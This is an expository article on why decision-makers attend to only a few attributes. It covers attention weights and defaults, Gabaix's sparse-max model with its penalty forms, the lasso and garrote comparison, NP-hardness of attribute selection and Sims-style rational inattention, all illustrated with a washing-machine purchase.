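# Why decision-makers consider only a few attributes: limited attention and processing costs

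## Attributes, attention and defaults

Limited attention, in decision theory and behavioural economics, is the tendency to base a choice on only some of the relevant facts, even when the others are free to use. Textbook economics assumes that buyers process all the information available to them. *Behavioral Inattention* (Gabaix, 2018) gives the example of choosing a bottle of wine for dinner. Buyers think about price and quality, but almost nobody thinks about their future income, the interest rate or what they might learn from drinking the wine, although these also matter in principle. One family of theories holds that considering each further fact uses up a scarce resource, so people leave out facts that would make little difference.

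The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who wanted to replace "economic man" in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) with someone whose reasoning fits the information and computing capacity people have. He saw no evidence that people carry out the calculations of classical theory in choices of any complexity, and suspected that they simplify their picture of the situation until they can handle it. Describing goods by their features owes more to Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1976), an argument he had first published a decade earlier. Lancaster assumed that goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions, and that people have preferences over these characteristics rather than the goods themselves. In consumer research, Shugan's *The Cost of Thinking* (1980) treated the effort of comparing products as a cost.

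### An option as a list of attributes

Take someone buying a washing machine. Her menu, meaning the set of options from which she chooses, is the row of machines in the shop. Each machine is a list of attributes, the dimensions on which the options differ: price, electricity use, drum size, noise, delivery time. The simplest way to get from the list to a single value is a weighted sum,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

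where xᵢ is the machine's level on attribute i and wᵢ is how much the buyer cares about one unit of it. If each decibel of noise is as bad for her as $5 on the price, a machine that is four decibels quieter can cost $20 more and come out level. The sum leaves no room for interactions (a large drum is worth no more on a quiet machine than on a loud one). That is a real restriction, and theorists mostly accept it because it keeps the arithmetic easy.

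A table can list the machines as rows and their attributes as columns. A buyer misses a row if she never notices a machine, perhaps because it is on the bottom shelf. Marketing researchers call the machines she does look at her consideration set, and Simon had already written of a "considered" subset of the available alternatives. She misses a column if she looks at every machine but never thinks about, say, noise. Theories of attention to attributes are about missed columns. Neither a price cut nor a quieter motor will sell her a machine she hasn't noticed. If she has only overlooked noise, a price cut makes any of the machines more attractive to her, but a quieter motor does not.

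A buyer may ignore an attribute because she does not know its value, or because she knows it but does not use it. Gabaix gives the example of an economist who can state the interest rate correctly but does not consider it when deciding what to pay for a sweater, although in theory she should. So while a wrong answer on a survey is a good sign of inattention, a right answer shows little about what enters the decision. Giving buyers information helps only when they lack it. Handel and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Frictions or Mental Gaps*, distinguish "frictions", such as the cost of searching for information, from "mental gaps", such as a relevant feature not being top of mind, and they find that most research on the losses from unused information does not separate the two.

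Hidden surcharges can involve both problems. Schulze, Aka and colleagues (2025), in *A Timeline of Cognitive Costs in Decision Making*, point out that sellers often add them after the buyer has agreed to the purchase, so she cannot take them into account. Even a buyer who could work out the full price may find it too laborious to add up once the seller has split it into parts.

People can care about an attribute without using it. Capon and Kuhn (1980), in *A Developmental Study of Consumer Information Processing Strategies*, had people at four age levels, from kindergarten to college, judge products that varied on four dimensions, and separately assessed how they felt about each dimension. The subjects had preferences on more dimensions than they took into account when rating the products. They did not combine two or more dimensions until late adolescence. In the notation above, the ratings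 looked as if w were zero for the unused dimensions, although it was not.

### The attention weight and the default value

To keep caring and attending apart, economists add a second number. The attention weight m runs from 0 (she ignores the attribute) to 1 (she uses it fully), and it governs what the buyer puts in place of the true value:

perceived value = m × true value + (1 − m) × default value.

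When a decision-maker pays no attention to an attribute, she acts on its default value, which Gabaix describes as the value that comes to mind spontaneously. He shows that most models of inattention are variants of a single equation.

Suppose only price and lifetime electricity cost matter. The buyer sees prices perfectly, but her attention weight on electricity cost is 0.4. Her default for that cost is $250, the average for machines of this kind.

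| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | $560 |
| Electricity, true | $300 | $200 |
| **Total, true** | **$800** | **$760** |
| Electricity, perceived | $270 | $230 |
| **Total, perceived** | **$770** | **$790** |

Machine B is $40 cheaper overall, but she buys A because she values B's $100 saving on electricity at only $40, less than the extra $60 on its price. She would buy B only if her attention weight were above 0.6.

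If A's electricity cost now rises by $50, to $350, the perceived cost rises by only $20, from $270 to $290, because the default does not change. She is now indifferent between the machines, though B would save her $90. In general, when an attribute changes, its perceived value changes by m times as much. A similar result holds for goods that people buy in varying amounts. If a buyer attends to the price with weight m and there are no income effects, a price change affects her demand m times as much as it would affect the demand of a fully attentive buyer facing the price she perceives.

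The $250 didn't affect the choice between A and B because it added equally to both totals, but it matters once she can buy neither. Suppose a laundry service would cost her $700 over the same period. With the $250 default, both machines look more expensive than that, and she rightly uses the laundry. With a default of zero, the machines seem to cost $620 and $640, and she buys one. Treating an unattended attribute as if it were worth nothing is called neglect, and Gabaix models inattention to add-on charges this way. For most other attributes he takes the default to be the average the person expects, though he allows for cruder defaults. For example, a good with an average price of $10.85 might have a default of $10. He also concedes that no systematic theory of defaults exists. This is a problem because a modeller who is free to pick the default can strongly influence whether people in the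 model buy at all. Experiments are needed to test whether people really fill in the average.

What does it mean to attend to something at 0.4? One answer is noise. Imagine that the buyer squints at the energy label and gets a rough reading, correct on average but with random error. Her best guess is then a compromise between the reading and what she expected beforehand, and the weight on the reading is

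m = σₓ² / (σₓ² + σₑ²),

where σₓ is the standard deviation of electricity costs across machines and σₑ that of her reading error. If costs vary by $50 and her readings err by about $61, m comes to 0.4. Her guess differs from one squint to the next, but its average follows the equation for perceived value. Many models keep the average and drop the noise.

An average weight of 0.4 could also come from a mixture in which 40 percent of buyers read the label carefully and the rest never look. In the table's example, all buyers choose A if each has a weight of exactly 0.4, but 40 percent choose B in the mixture.

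### What is scarce

Limited working memory is usually the first explanation offered for why people consider only a few attributes. Psychologists since the 1950s have put its capacity at around seven items, and a choice among a few machines with five attributes each involves far more. Time is another possible explanation, as is mental effort, which people find unpleasant and will give things up to avoid. Schulze and colleagues sort the costs by when they arise. Before the decision, the person has to build a picture of the problem and hold it in mind. While she decides, each step of calculation takes time, and she also bears the opportunity cost, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. Someone choosing a phone can rate every model on several attributes, weight the ratings and add them up, or she can avoid most of that work by asking a friend who knows about phones.

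The biological basis of mental effort is unsettled. An early proposal that thinking depletes glucose in the brain has not held up, and the brain's total energy use barely differs between activity and rest. Vision also requires a great deal of computation, yet it feels effortless. Schulze and colleagues report a newer finding that the chemical glutamate builds up in part of the prefrontal cortex after long mental exertion, such as six hours on a working-memory task, but they want to see this in other tasks before relying on it.

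Economists have mostly left the source of limited attention unspecified. Gabaix mentions limited working memory, limited ability to carry out complex calculations and a lack of readily accessible knowledge, then represents them all with m. This is convenient, but the same m can describe buyers who need different help. A buyer short of time will do better with another ten minutes, while one short of working memory may need pencil and paper. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, have since tried to model the underlying process by treating the mind as a small economy that produces decisions from cognitive operations. In their theory, a task is complex when thinking about it is unproductive.

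Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) review the psychology in *The Economics of Attention* and conclude that attention reflects many separate limits, from the small area of the retina that sees sharply to the control of thought. They still defend modelling attention as a single resource when one limit dominates or several are tightly coordinated. Working memory and the mental control that directs it often meet one of these conditions in deliberate thinking, which covers much of what economists care about.

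### A budget of attention or a price for it

A modeller can represent scarce attention as a fixed budget, so that the attention weights add up to no more than some total M. Or she can leave the total unrestricted and subtract κ (kappa) from utility for each unit of attention. Gabaix's *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014) uses the second method, and its decision-maker becomes the fully rational one of the textbooks when κ is zero.

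A limited attention budget implies a price per unit of attention. Suppose that extra attention to any attribute brings diminishing returns, and that the buyer has used up her budget. If the last unit of attention does more good on electricity than on noise, she should shift attention from noise to electricity. She should keep reallocating until the last unit yields the same benefit on every attribute to which she gives partial attention. This common yield, λ, is also the value per unit of a slightly larger budget, and it is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. A buyer with no limit on her attention, but who faced a price of κ = λ per unit, would choose the same weights.

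The equivalence holds only for one decision at a time. If a hotel manager buys fifty identical machines instead of one, every mistake costs fifty times as much. Under a fixed attention budget, her weights don't change and λ rises fiftyfold, whereas under a fixed price of attention, she studies the labels more closely.

Some evidence suggests that people have a limited budget of attention. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman in which people worked on two tasks at once and earned money on either only if they did the primary one perfectly. They protected the primary task completely and gave the other whatever capacity was left from second to second. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz think of attention as a roughly constant flow that can't be stored, though people can increase it somewhat for a while. But choosing a washing machine takes up only a small part of anyone's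 week, and attention spent on it is taken from everything else the buyer might think about. For a single purchase, then, even a strictly fixed weekly budget has much the same effect as a processing cost for each bit of attention used.

Simon would have objected to both versions. His central argument was that the decision-maker "does not in general know these costs" and has no set of weights for comparing the different components of a pay-off. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige might instead set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three. The objection is strongest if people have to work out their attention weights consciously, because that calculation would use up the attention it was meant to save. Gabaix suggests instead that fast, largely unconscious processes pick the few attributes worth considering, and slow, deliberate thought then works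 with those. This is psychologically plausible, but it attributes the optimising to processes that nobody can observe.

### Goals and stimuli

Psychologists distinguish attention that a person's goals direct from attention that a stimulus catches. A buyer who wants lower bills looks for the energy label, while a red discount sticker draws her eye to the price whether or not she meant to look. Goal-directed attention is slower to start, sometimes by a factor of ten, and lasts longer. Stimulus-driven attention responds more to contrast than to absolute levels, so a dot stands out when it moves slower or faster than the dots around it. Each kind of attention can interfere with the other. In one experiment that Loewenstein and Wojtowicz report, people searched for a letter inside a diamond among letters inside circles, and took significantly longer when one of the circles had a different colour.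 Goals can also change what catches the eye. For example, people on safari notice orange stripes more easily after being warned about tigers.

In the washing machine example, m should depend on different things under the two kinds of attention. If goals direct the buyer's attention, the weight she gives noise should depend on how much noise usually matters in choices like hers, and one odd machine in the shop should make little difference. If stimuli direct it, one very loud machine in the row could make her give noise more weight when comparing two quiet ones.

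## Selecting attributes with a penalty

A buyer whose goals direct her attention should give most of it to the attributes that usually matter for her decision. Gabaix turned this idea into a two-step procedure, the sparse max. First, the decision-maker picks an attention weight for each attribute, balancing the mistakes that inattention would cause against a penalty for paying attention. Then she chooses the best action as if her simplified picture were accurate. The name refers to sparsity, meaning that most attention weights are exactly zero.

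### The loss from ignoring an attribute

Suppose someone is deciding what to offer for a second-hand washing machine. She would offer $300 for one that is average in every respect, and she knows how each attribute should change that figure. If xᵢ is the distance of attribute i from its average, and bᵢ is the change in her offer that one unit of it calls for, the best adjustment to the $300 is

a = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ.

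She uses the averages as default values, so an attribute she ignores adds zero to the sum. How much an attribute usually matters depends on both b and how much machines differ in that attribute, so its importance s is b times the standard deviation σ.

| Attribute | Effect on the offer (b) | Standard deviation (σ) | Importance (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | $25 per year | 4 years | $100 |
| Electricity cost | $1 per dollar | $60 | $60 |
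| Drum size | $15 per kilogram | 2 kilograms | $30 |
| Noise | $5 per decibel | 4 decibels | $20 |
| Delivery time | $5 per day | 2 days | $10 |

(The table leaves out the signs. A bigger drum raises her offer and more of anything else lowers it.)

She wastes money if she offers too much and may lose the machine if she offers too little. In Gabaix's basic case, a mistake of size d causes a loss of ½d², so small mistakes are nearly harmless, but the loss grows quickly as mistakes get larger. In any smooth problem, the loss is also roughly quadratic close to the best choice.

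With attention weights m₁ to mₙ, she adjusts her offer by m₁b₁x₁ + … + mₙbₙxₙ, and her mistake is what she leaves out:

(1 − m₁)b₁x₁ + … + (1 − mₙ)bₙxₙ.

Squaring this gives one squared term per attribute and a cross term for every pair. If the attributes are uncorrelated, the cross terms average zero across machines, and the average of xᵢ² is σᵢ². Her expected loss is therefore

½ [(1 − m₁)²s₁² + … + (1 − mₙ)²sₙ²].

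The expected loss from ignoring an attribute is proportional to the square of its importance. Age is ten times as important as delivery time, so ignoring it increases her expected loss a hundred times as much. The five importances, in tens of dollars, are 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 150. If she ignores all five attributes and offers $300 for every machine, her expected loss is 75. If she ignores only drum size, noise and delivery time, it is 7.

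Gabaix extends the same weights to choosing one machine from several in a shop, where the buyer has no amount to set. Here σ is the standard deviation of the attribute across the machines on offer.

### Fixed, linear and quadratic penalties

Without a penalty on attention, the decision-maker would set every weight mᵢ to 1. Gabaix adds the penalty κ(m₁^α + … + mₙ^α), where κ is the attention cost and α determines how the penalty grows as she attends more closely. She minimises the sum of the loss and the penalty. Each attribute has its own terms in this sum, so she can choose each weight separately.

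With α = 0, the decision-maker incurs a fixed penalty κ for considering an attribute, however much she uses it. If she considers it at all, she therefore uses it fully, which reduces her loss by ½s². The attribute is worth considering if s² is at least 2κ.

With α = 1 every extra bit of attention costs the same. Raising m slightly lowers the loss at a rate of (1 − m)s² and raises the penalty at a rate of κ. She stops where the two are equal, which gives

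m = max(0, 1 − κ/s²).

If s² is below κ, not even the first bit of attention is worth its price, and she ignores the attribute.

When α = 2, the marginal penalty on attention is 2κm, which starts at zero and rises with m. Setting it equal to the marginal benefit, (1 − m)s², gives m = s²/(s² + 2κ).

Here are the weights for the second-hand machine when κ is 9:

| Attribute | s | Fixed (α = 0) | Linear (α = 1) | Quadratic (α = 2) |
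|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Electricity cost | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Drum size | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Noise | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Delivery time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the second step, she calculates her offer. If a machine is two years newer than average, costs $80 more in electricity and is six decibels quieter, the three adjustments are +$50, −$80 and +$30, so the right offer is $300. With the linear weights, she adds $45.50 for age, subtracts $60 for electricity and ignores noise, so she offers $285.50.

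Gabaix proves that only α = 1 allows weights to be exactly zero and also to change without jumps. When α is above 1, the first bit of attention adds almost no penalty, so she pays some attention to every attribute, even delivery time. In Gabaix's example of a decision to which more than 10,000 facts are relevant in principle, including recent discoveries of copper, a person with a quadratic penalty would consider all of them a little. When α is below 1, the first bit of attention adds the most penalty and each further bit adds less, so she either ignores an attribute or gives it a weight well above zero. At s² = 18, for example, the linear and quadratic weights both pass smoothly through 0.5, while the fixed-cost weight jumps from 0 to 1.

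Gabaix dislikes the jumps because they would make demand curves discontinuous, which he considers empirically implausible. This argument is stronger for markets than for individuals, since one buyer may well ignore electricity until a bill shocks her and then think about it constantly. Across many buyers, such jumps average out, and Gabaix shows that in quadratic problems a population with varied fixed costs can behave on average exactly like one person with a linear penalty. But this requires a rather specific distribution of fixed costs, which Gabaix assumes and does not measure. With κ at 9, everyone's fixed cost must be at least 4.5, half must be below 9, and a tenth must be above 45.

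In another version of the sparse max, the decision-maker sets her weights after a first glance at the actual values, using the size of xᵢ in place of σᵢ. Gabaix illustrates this with the sum 20 − 5 + 600 + 12 − 232 + 3 − 10,000 + 454 − 2,000. Someone in a hurry picks out the 10,000, the 2,000 and the 600 by size, then restores their signs and adds them to get −11,400. The exact answer is −11,148.

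Exact zeros can also affect how firms set prices. If buyers don't notice small departures from the price they are used to, a seller pricing within that unnoticed range has no reason to charge less than the top of it. *Online Appendix for “A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality”* (Gabaix, 2014) gives an example in which buyers are used to a price of 8.70 and miss any deviation smaller than 0.22. The seller charges 8.92 whether a unit costs 6.20 or 7.40 to make. Once the cost falls below 6.16, the price drops straight to 7.43, much like a sale in a shop. Changing prices costs this seller nothing, so the rigidity comes entirely from the buyers' inattention.

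### The lasso and the garrote

Gabaix took the linear penalty from statistics, where people who predict something from many variables have a similar problem. They can keep some variables and drop the rest, but this is unstable. *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote* (Breiman, 1995) reports that removing a single observation can drastically change the resulting equation. They can also use ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and is stable, but it never drops a variable.

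Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed limiting the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The lasso shrinks some coefficients and sets others to exactly zero. If the variables are uncorrelated and on the same scale, it subtracts a constant γ from every positive coefficient and sets to zero any that would turn negative.

Gabaix describes the case α = 1 as a lasso penalty, but the sparse max does not subtract a constant. For an attribute with a standard deviation of 1, the buyer's response is mb, which works out as b − κ/b. That is the formula of Breiman's nonnegative garrote, the method that prompted Tibshirani to devise the lasso. Breiman starts from the ordinary estimate β of each coefficient and multiplies it by a factor c that cannot be negative, with a limit on the sum of the factors. In the uncorrelated case the best factor is

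c = max(0, 1 − λ²/β²),

where λ depends on how tight the limit is. With κ for λ² and s for β, this is the attention weight under the linear penalty. The lasso penalises the coefficient itself, whereas the garrote and the sparse max penalise the number that multiplies it.

In a 2011 working paper, Gabaix had penalised the coefficient, which led to the same constant subtraction as in the lasso. The choice of what to penalise matters most for important attributes. The table below shows the response, in tens of dollars, to a typical difference in each attribute when both methods ignore attributes with an importance of 3 or less.

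| Attribute | Full response | Lasso | Garrote and sparse max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 10 | 7 | 9.1 |
| Electricity cost | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Drum size | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A buyer who followed the lasso would adjust her offer by $30 too little for age, for electricity, and even for an attribute that typically moved her offer by $300. Under the sparse max, the later version, the shortfalls would be $9, $15 and $3. The sparse max seems to describe people more sensibly, since it would be odd to misjudge the value of a house's location by the same dollar amount as the value of its doorbell.

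Gabaix also considered using the penalty only to decide which attributes to drop, then giving the rest full weight. He rejected this in the 2011 paper, partly because it brings the jumps back and partly because he thought people underreact even to things they have noticed.

The resemblance to statistics is only mathematical. Statisticians shrink coefficients because estimates from limited data contain noise, and shrinking can improve predictions. Breiman tried this on 330 days of ozone readings from Los Angeles, with 44 candidate variables. Ordinary subset selection kept five variables, with an estimated prediction error of 10.0, while the garrote kept seven, with an error of 9.0. The washing machine buyer knows every b exactly, so shrinking can only make her offers worse on average. She accepts this because attention takes effort. The success of the lasso and the garrote at prediction is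 therefore no evidence that people choose attributes this way.

### Correlated attributes

Gabaix also objects that fixed costs make the problem intractable. Each attribute is either included or left out, so n attributes have 2ⁿ possible subsets, or about 10³⁰⁰ for a thousand attributes. But a large number of subsets doesn't by itself make a problem hard. The buyer in the example has 32 possible subsets and doesn't need to compare them, because she can check each attribute against the cutoff separately.

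That shortcut fails when attributes are correlated, because one attribute can then stand in for others. Suppose, for example, that a buyer cares about a machine's running costs, the sum of electricity and water costs, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The machine also has a star rating that tracks the sum with some error. If she can look at only one attribute, she should choose the star rating, which accounts for 80 percent of the variance in running costs, against 50 percent for electricity alone. With two, she should choose electricity and water, which together determine running costs exactly. If she instead starts with the star rating and adds the most useful second attribute, she accounts for only 83 percent of the variance. Tibshirani mentions the same problem in regression, where the best set of five variables may not include the best set of four.

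Finding the k attributes that best predict the right action is the same task as finding the best k explanatory variables for a regression. Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues prove in *Fact-Free Learning* that it is NP-complete, for every r above zero, to decide whether some set of at most k variables explains at least a share r of the variance. Anyone can check a proposed set quickly, but nobody knows a method for finding one whose running time is sure to grow only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Such a method would give fast methods for all problems whose solutions are quick to check, and whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

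Aragones and colleagues prove this by translating a known hard puzzle, Exact Cover, into a regression. The puzzle gives a set of elements and a list of its subsets, and the task is to find subsets from the list that together contain every element exactly once. Each element becomes an observation, and each subset becomes a variable that equals 1 for the elements it contains and 0 for the others. The quantity to predict equals 1 for every element. If some subsets solve the puzzle, their variables add up to exactly 1 for every element, which is a perfect fit. But a regression could also fit perfectly with fractional coefficients, which would not correspond to a solution. Aragones and colleagues rule this out by pairing each variable with a dummy variable and adding observations that force the regression to use exactly one of each pair, with a coefficient of 1. A fast method for the regression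 would therefore solve the puzzle too.

A second theorem drops the limit k and uses adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalizes each additional variable. This is closer to a fixed cost per attribute, and the problem is still NP-complete.

Aragones and colleagues consider picking the best 13 variables out of 100. Checking every set means running about 7 × 10¹⁵ regressions, which would take more than 22 years on a computer that runs ten million a second. But checking every pair takes only 4,950 regressions. For a fixed number of chosen attributes, the work grows polynomially with the number available, so the theorem matters little for a shopper who would only ever use two. Aragones and colleagues also don't determine how close a quick method could get to the best set, although they note that many similar problems are hard even to approximate. That question is probably more important for people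 who are content with a reasonably good set.

The theorem fits the familiar experience that a good attribute can be hard to think of but obvious once somebody mentions it. In an imaginary conversation from the paper, Ann thinks Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name a war between two democracies. She struggles to name one and changes her mind. Bob told her no new facts, but she had never sorted wars by the type of government involved. Aragones and colleagues add that people may look for better rules by adding, dropping or swapping one or two attributes at a time. This can leave them stuck with a mediocre set, and two people with the same information can end up relying on different attributes.

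The linear penalty avoids most of this trouble. With correlated attributes the cross terms no longer vanish, and the loss becomes

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − mᵢ)(1 − mⱼ) bᵢbⱼσᵢⱼ,

where σᵢⱼ is the covariance of attributes i and j. The sum of this loss and a linear penalty is convex, or bowl-shaped, so someone who keeps moving downhill always reaches the bottom, and a computer can find it easily.

But convexity is only part of why the sparse max is easier than the regression problem. The sparse max also leaves out proxies, which are largely why the regression problem is hard. For example, the star rating has no effect of its own on running costs once electricity and water are in the sum, so its b is zero and a sparse-max buyer never uses it. Real shoppers use star ratings a good deal, presumably to avoid reading the rest of the label.

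In the 2018 survey, Gabaix simplifies further by assuming the decision-maker chooses her weights as if all correlations were zero. In an appendix, he defends this as realistic. A statistician might know that salmon, a luxury, tends to cost more when the economy is growing quickly, but a shopper whose wage has just gone up may not infer anything about the price of salmon.

### Choosing attention is work too

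The sparse max replaces one optimisation with two, which seems to add effort rather than save it. To choose her weights perfectly, the buyer would have to work out, for every possible set of weights, what she would offer for each machine and how much she would lose by it. This is harder than working out the right offer. If she simplifies this choice to save effort, she has to decide how much to simplify it, and so on without end. Economists call this the infinite regress problem and trace it to Simon.

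Gabaix stops the regress by assuming that the decision-maker solves a simplified version of the attention problem, with a quadratic loss. When utility really is quadratic, as in the washing machine example, the simplified version gives exactly the right weights. Otherwise it is a good approximation as long as the attributes stay fairly close to their defaults. The simplification makes the first step easy for an economist to solve, but it doesn't show that a person could solve it with less effort than the original problem.

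His better reply is that the decision-maker can choose the weights once and reuse them. Suppose a dealer values 100 second-hand machines. Using all five attributes takes 500 multiplications, and using two takes 200. Even if choosing the weights is as much work as valuing several machines, the dealer does less work overall. The argument is convincing for people who often make similar decisions, such as dealers and supermarket shoppers. It is weaker for someone who buys a washing machine every ten years, unless she can reuse weights from other purchases. It doesn't apply to the version where the decision-maker sets her weights after glancing at the actual values, because she then has to choose new weights each time.

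A related objection is that she has to know what matters before she looks. In the main version of the sparse max, she has to know that noise typically moves her offer by about $20, but not how loud this particular machine is. Gabaix thinks people often have an intuitive sense of which variables are important, at least in ordinary circumstances, and the model requires no more than that. He evaluates importance at the default, so she doesn't have to work out what would matter in unusual situations.

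This causes errors in unusual situations. If a machine is 40 decibels louder than average, the noise should lower her offer by $200, but her weight on noise is zero, so she offers as much as she would for a quiet one. In the version with a first glance, noise gets a weight of 0.98 and she hardly errs. But then she must already have registered the noise in order to decide whether to think about it. Gabaix accepts this and attributes the registering to the unconscious processes that he thinks do the selecting. This is believable for a loud noise, but less so for a clause on page nine of a warranty, which no unconscious process can weigh until somebody has read it. Neither version explains how she came to know how important each attribute is, which is a question for theories of learning.

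### Axioms and the attention cost

Decision theorists usually like a model to come with axioms, which are conditions on choices that hold if and only if the person behaves as the model describes. Anyone can then test the model by observing choices alone. The sparse max has no axioms. Gabaix replies that prospect theory, hyperbolic discounting and models of fairness also started without axioms and proved useful, and that the axioms sometimes came later. That is a fair defence of using the model in the meantime, but without axioms it is harder to say which choices would contradict the sparse max for every value of κ.

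So a lot depends on κ, which the theory does not determine. Part of the difficulty is one of units. κ is an amount of utility, so if an economist measures utility in cents instead of dollars, κ has to change as well. Gabaix's remedy is to make κ proportional to the total importance of the problem:

κ = κ̄ (s₁² + … + sₙ²),

where κ̄ is a pure number. In the washing machine example, κ̄ is 9/150, or 6 percent, and the buyer ignores any attribute that accounts for 6 percent or less of the variance in the right offer. Drum size accounts for exactly 6 percent and just misses out. Since the shares add up to 100 percent, she can never attend to more than 16 attributes, however many there are. As a rough baseline, the online appendix suggests that people look for information that accounts for at least 10 percent of the variance, which would allow fewer than ten.

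A drawback of the proportional version is that attention doesn't depend on the stakes. If every attribute becomes twice as important, κ quadruples and the attention weights don't change, so a person thinks no harder about a house than about a toaster whose attributes have the same relative importance. Gabaix recommends keeping κ fixed, so that attention rises with the stakes, when a model is meant to show that people think little about small decisions.

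In 2018 Gabaix estimated κ̄ from published measurements of attention to less visible costs such as taxes and shipping. He measured each cost as a share of the good's price and found a cutoff of 3 percent, not far from an earlier guess of 5 percent. The penalty he fitted added a quadratic term to the linear one, and the estimated coefficient on that term was large. With this cutoff, an add-on worth 30 percent of the price would have an attention weight of 0.99 under the linear penalty alone, but the quadratic term lowers it to 0.68. Attention seems to rise with importance much more slowly than the linear penalty implies, and Gabaix needed a second free parameter to capture this.

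A single κ also implies that every attribute is equally hard to think about. Gabaix concedes that the model cannot explain why a change in taxes is harder to pay attention to than a funny story. Giving each attribute its own cost κᵢ would allow for such differences, but a modeller could then fit any weight strictly between 0 and 1 perfectly by setting κᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)sᵢ². Costs that vary by attribute are therefore informative only if evidence other than the choices themselves determines them.

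Gabaix and Graeber try to derive the cost of thinking from the structure of the task. They say this cost has proven harder to model than the benefit. In their theory, a permanent rise in income is simple to respond to, because someone who earns $1 more in every period can spend $1 more in every period. A change in the interest rate is more complex, because she has to consider how many periods lie ahead and how willing she is to shift spending between them. The theory therefore predicts that she will underreact more to the interest rate than to income, even when the two matter equally. Some attributes still get no attention in their model, but only for certain values of a parameter that governs how quickly extra effort brings benefits. They do not offer axioms either.

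With the linear penalty, the neglected fraction 1 − m of any attribute that gets some attention equals κ/s². If κ is the same for all attributes and stays fixed, doubling how much an attribute varies should therefore cut its neglected fraction to a quarter. If electricity costs varied by $120 instead of $60, the buyer's weight on them should rise from 0.75 to about 0.94. This prediction could easily be wrong, but in the 2014 paper Gabaix knew of no experiment that had measured the exact shape of the relationship, and he suggested that someone run one.

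## Paying for information about attributes

Gabaix penalizes attention weights directly and does not specify what a buyer does to raise them. Rational inattention, a theory that the macroeconomist Christopher Sims set out in papers from 1998 onwards, instead penalizes the information she takes in. Anything she might want to know is available, but taking it in takes effort, so she decides how much to learn and about what. Her attention weights follow from what she learns. Whether any of them are zero depends on the kinds of information she can choose from and how many decisions she makes.

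### Measuring information

Before she looks at a machine, the buyer has a prior, meaning her beliefs about which values are possible and how likely each one is. She then receives a signal, which can be anything that depends on the truth, such as a glance at the energy label or an answer from a sales assistant. She updates her beliefs and acts on her best guess. In many older models the modeller chooses the signal, but in Sims's theory the buyer designs it herself. She could learn exactly how noisy the machine is and nothing else, or only whether it is worth more than $300.

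To put a price on such different signals, Sims needed a common measure of how much they convey. He took it from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon measured the uncertainty in a belief by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the possible values. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Eight equally likely values have an entropy of three bits, and it also takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which of the eight is the true one.

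The mutual information between a signal and the truth is the average amount by which the signal reduces entropy. Suppose half of all machines are loud, and a sales assistant describes them correctly nine times out of ten. Before asking, the buyer faces one bit of uncertainty. After the answer she is 90 percent sure, which leaves 0.47 bits, so she has gained 0.53 bits. In the standard model, she pays a cost λ (lambda) for each unit of mutual information. In Sims's 2003 paper, the decision-maker has a fixed budget of information instead.

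Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) gives this cost a concrete meaning. If someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions in the most efficient way, and each question costs the same, her total cost is proportional to the mutual information. This assumes that somebody can answer her questions, because entropy measures the cost of passing on an answer but not the cost of finding it. Gabaix points out that the 1,000th binary digit of √17 has an entropy of just one bit, although working it out takes far more effort than hearing the result of a coin toss.

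### One decision and any signal

The buyer in the earlier example is deciding what to offer for a second-hand washing machine. With importance measured in tens of dollars, the squared importances of the five attributes add up to 150, which is the variance of the right offer. We assume that the attributes are normally distributed, which makes the best signal easy to find.

If two machines deserve the same offer, the buyer gains nothing by telling them apart. One may be old and quiet and the other new and loud, but she would be paying for information that wouldn't change her offer. The best signal therefore measures the right offer directly, with some error.

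For a normal distribution, one bit of information halves the standard deviation. The expected loss is half the remaining variance, so each bit cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value, from 75 to 18.8, then 4.7, then 1.2. If the cost λ is 9 per unit of information measured with natural logarithms, a bit costs 6.2. The first bit reduces the loss by 56 and the second by 14, but the third would reduce it by only 3.5, so she stops after about two.

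The exact answer comes from the weight m that she puts on her reading. A share 1 − m of the variance then remains, so her loss is ½(1 − m) × 150 and the information she has taken in is ½ ln(1/(1 − m)). The sum of the loss and the cost of information is smallest at

m = 1 − λ/150 = 0.94.

This weight applies to every term in the sum. If a machine's delivery time should lower the offer by $10, the buyer lowers it by $9.40 on average, and if its age should lower the offer by $100, she lowers it by $94. Gabaix calls this uniform dampening. The buyer uses all five attributes unless λ is 150 or more, in which case she ignores them all and offers $300 for every machine.

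It is hard to picture a buyer having a rough idea of the right offer without looking at the machine's age or energy label. She could ask a knowledgeable friend what to pay, but then the friend would have looked at them. Gabaix describes a "black box" that sees the truth and returns a noisy recommendation.

### A separate signal for each attribute

A buyer may have to read each attribute separately, with independent errors. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) treat this kind of limit as an extra constraint on the basic model and cite Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's 2009 price-setting model as an example. Firms in that model pay more attention to their own conditions than to the economy as a whole because their own conditions vary more, so their prices respond more strongly to firm-specific news than to news about the economy.

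The buyer now has a loss and an information cost for each attribute. For an attribute of importance s, they add up to

½(1 − m)s² + ½λ ln(1/(1 − m)).

Raising m slightly lowers the loss at a rate of ½s² and raises the cost at a rate of λ/(2(1 − m)). The two are equal when (1 − m)s² = λ, so the best weight is

m = max(0, 1 − λ/s²).

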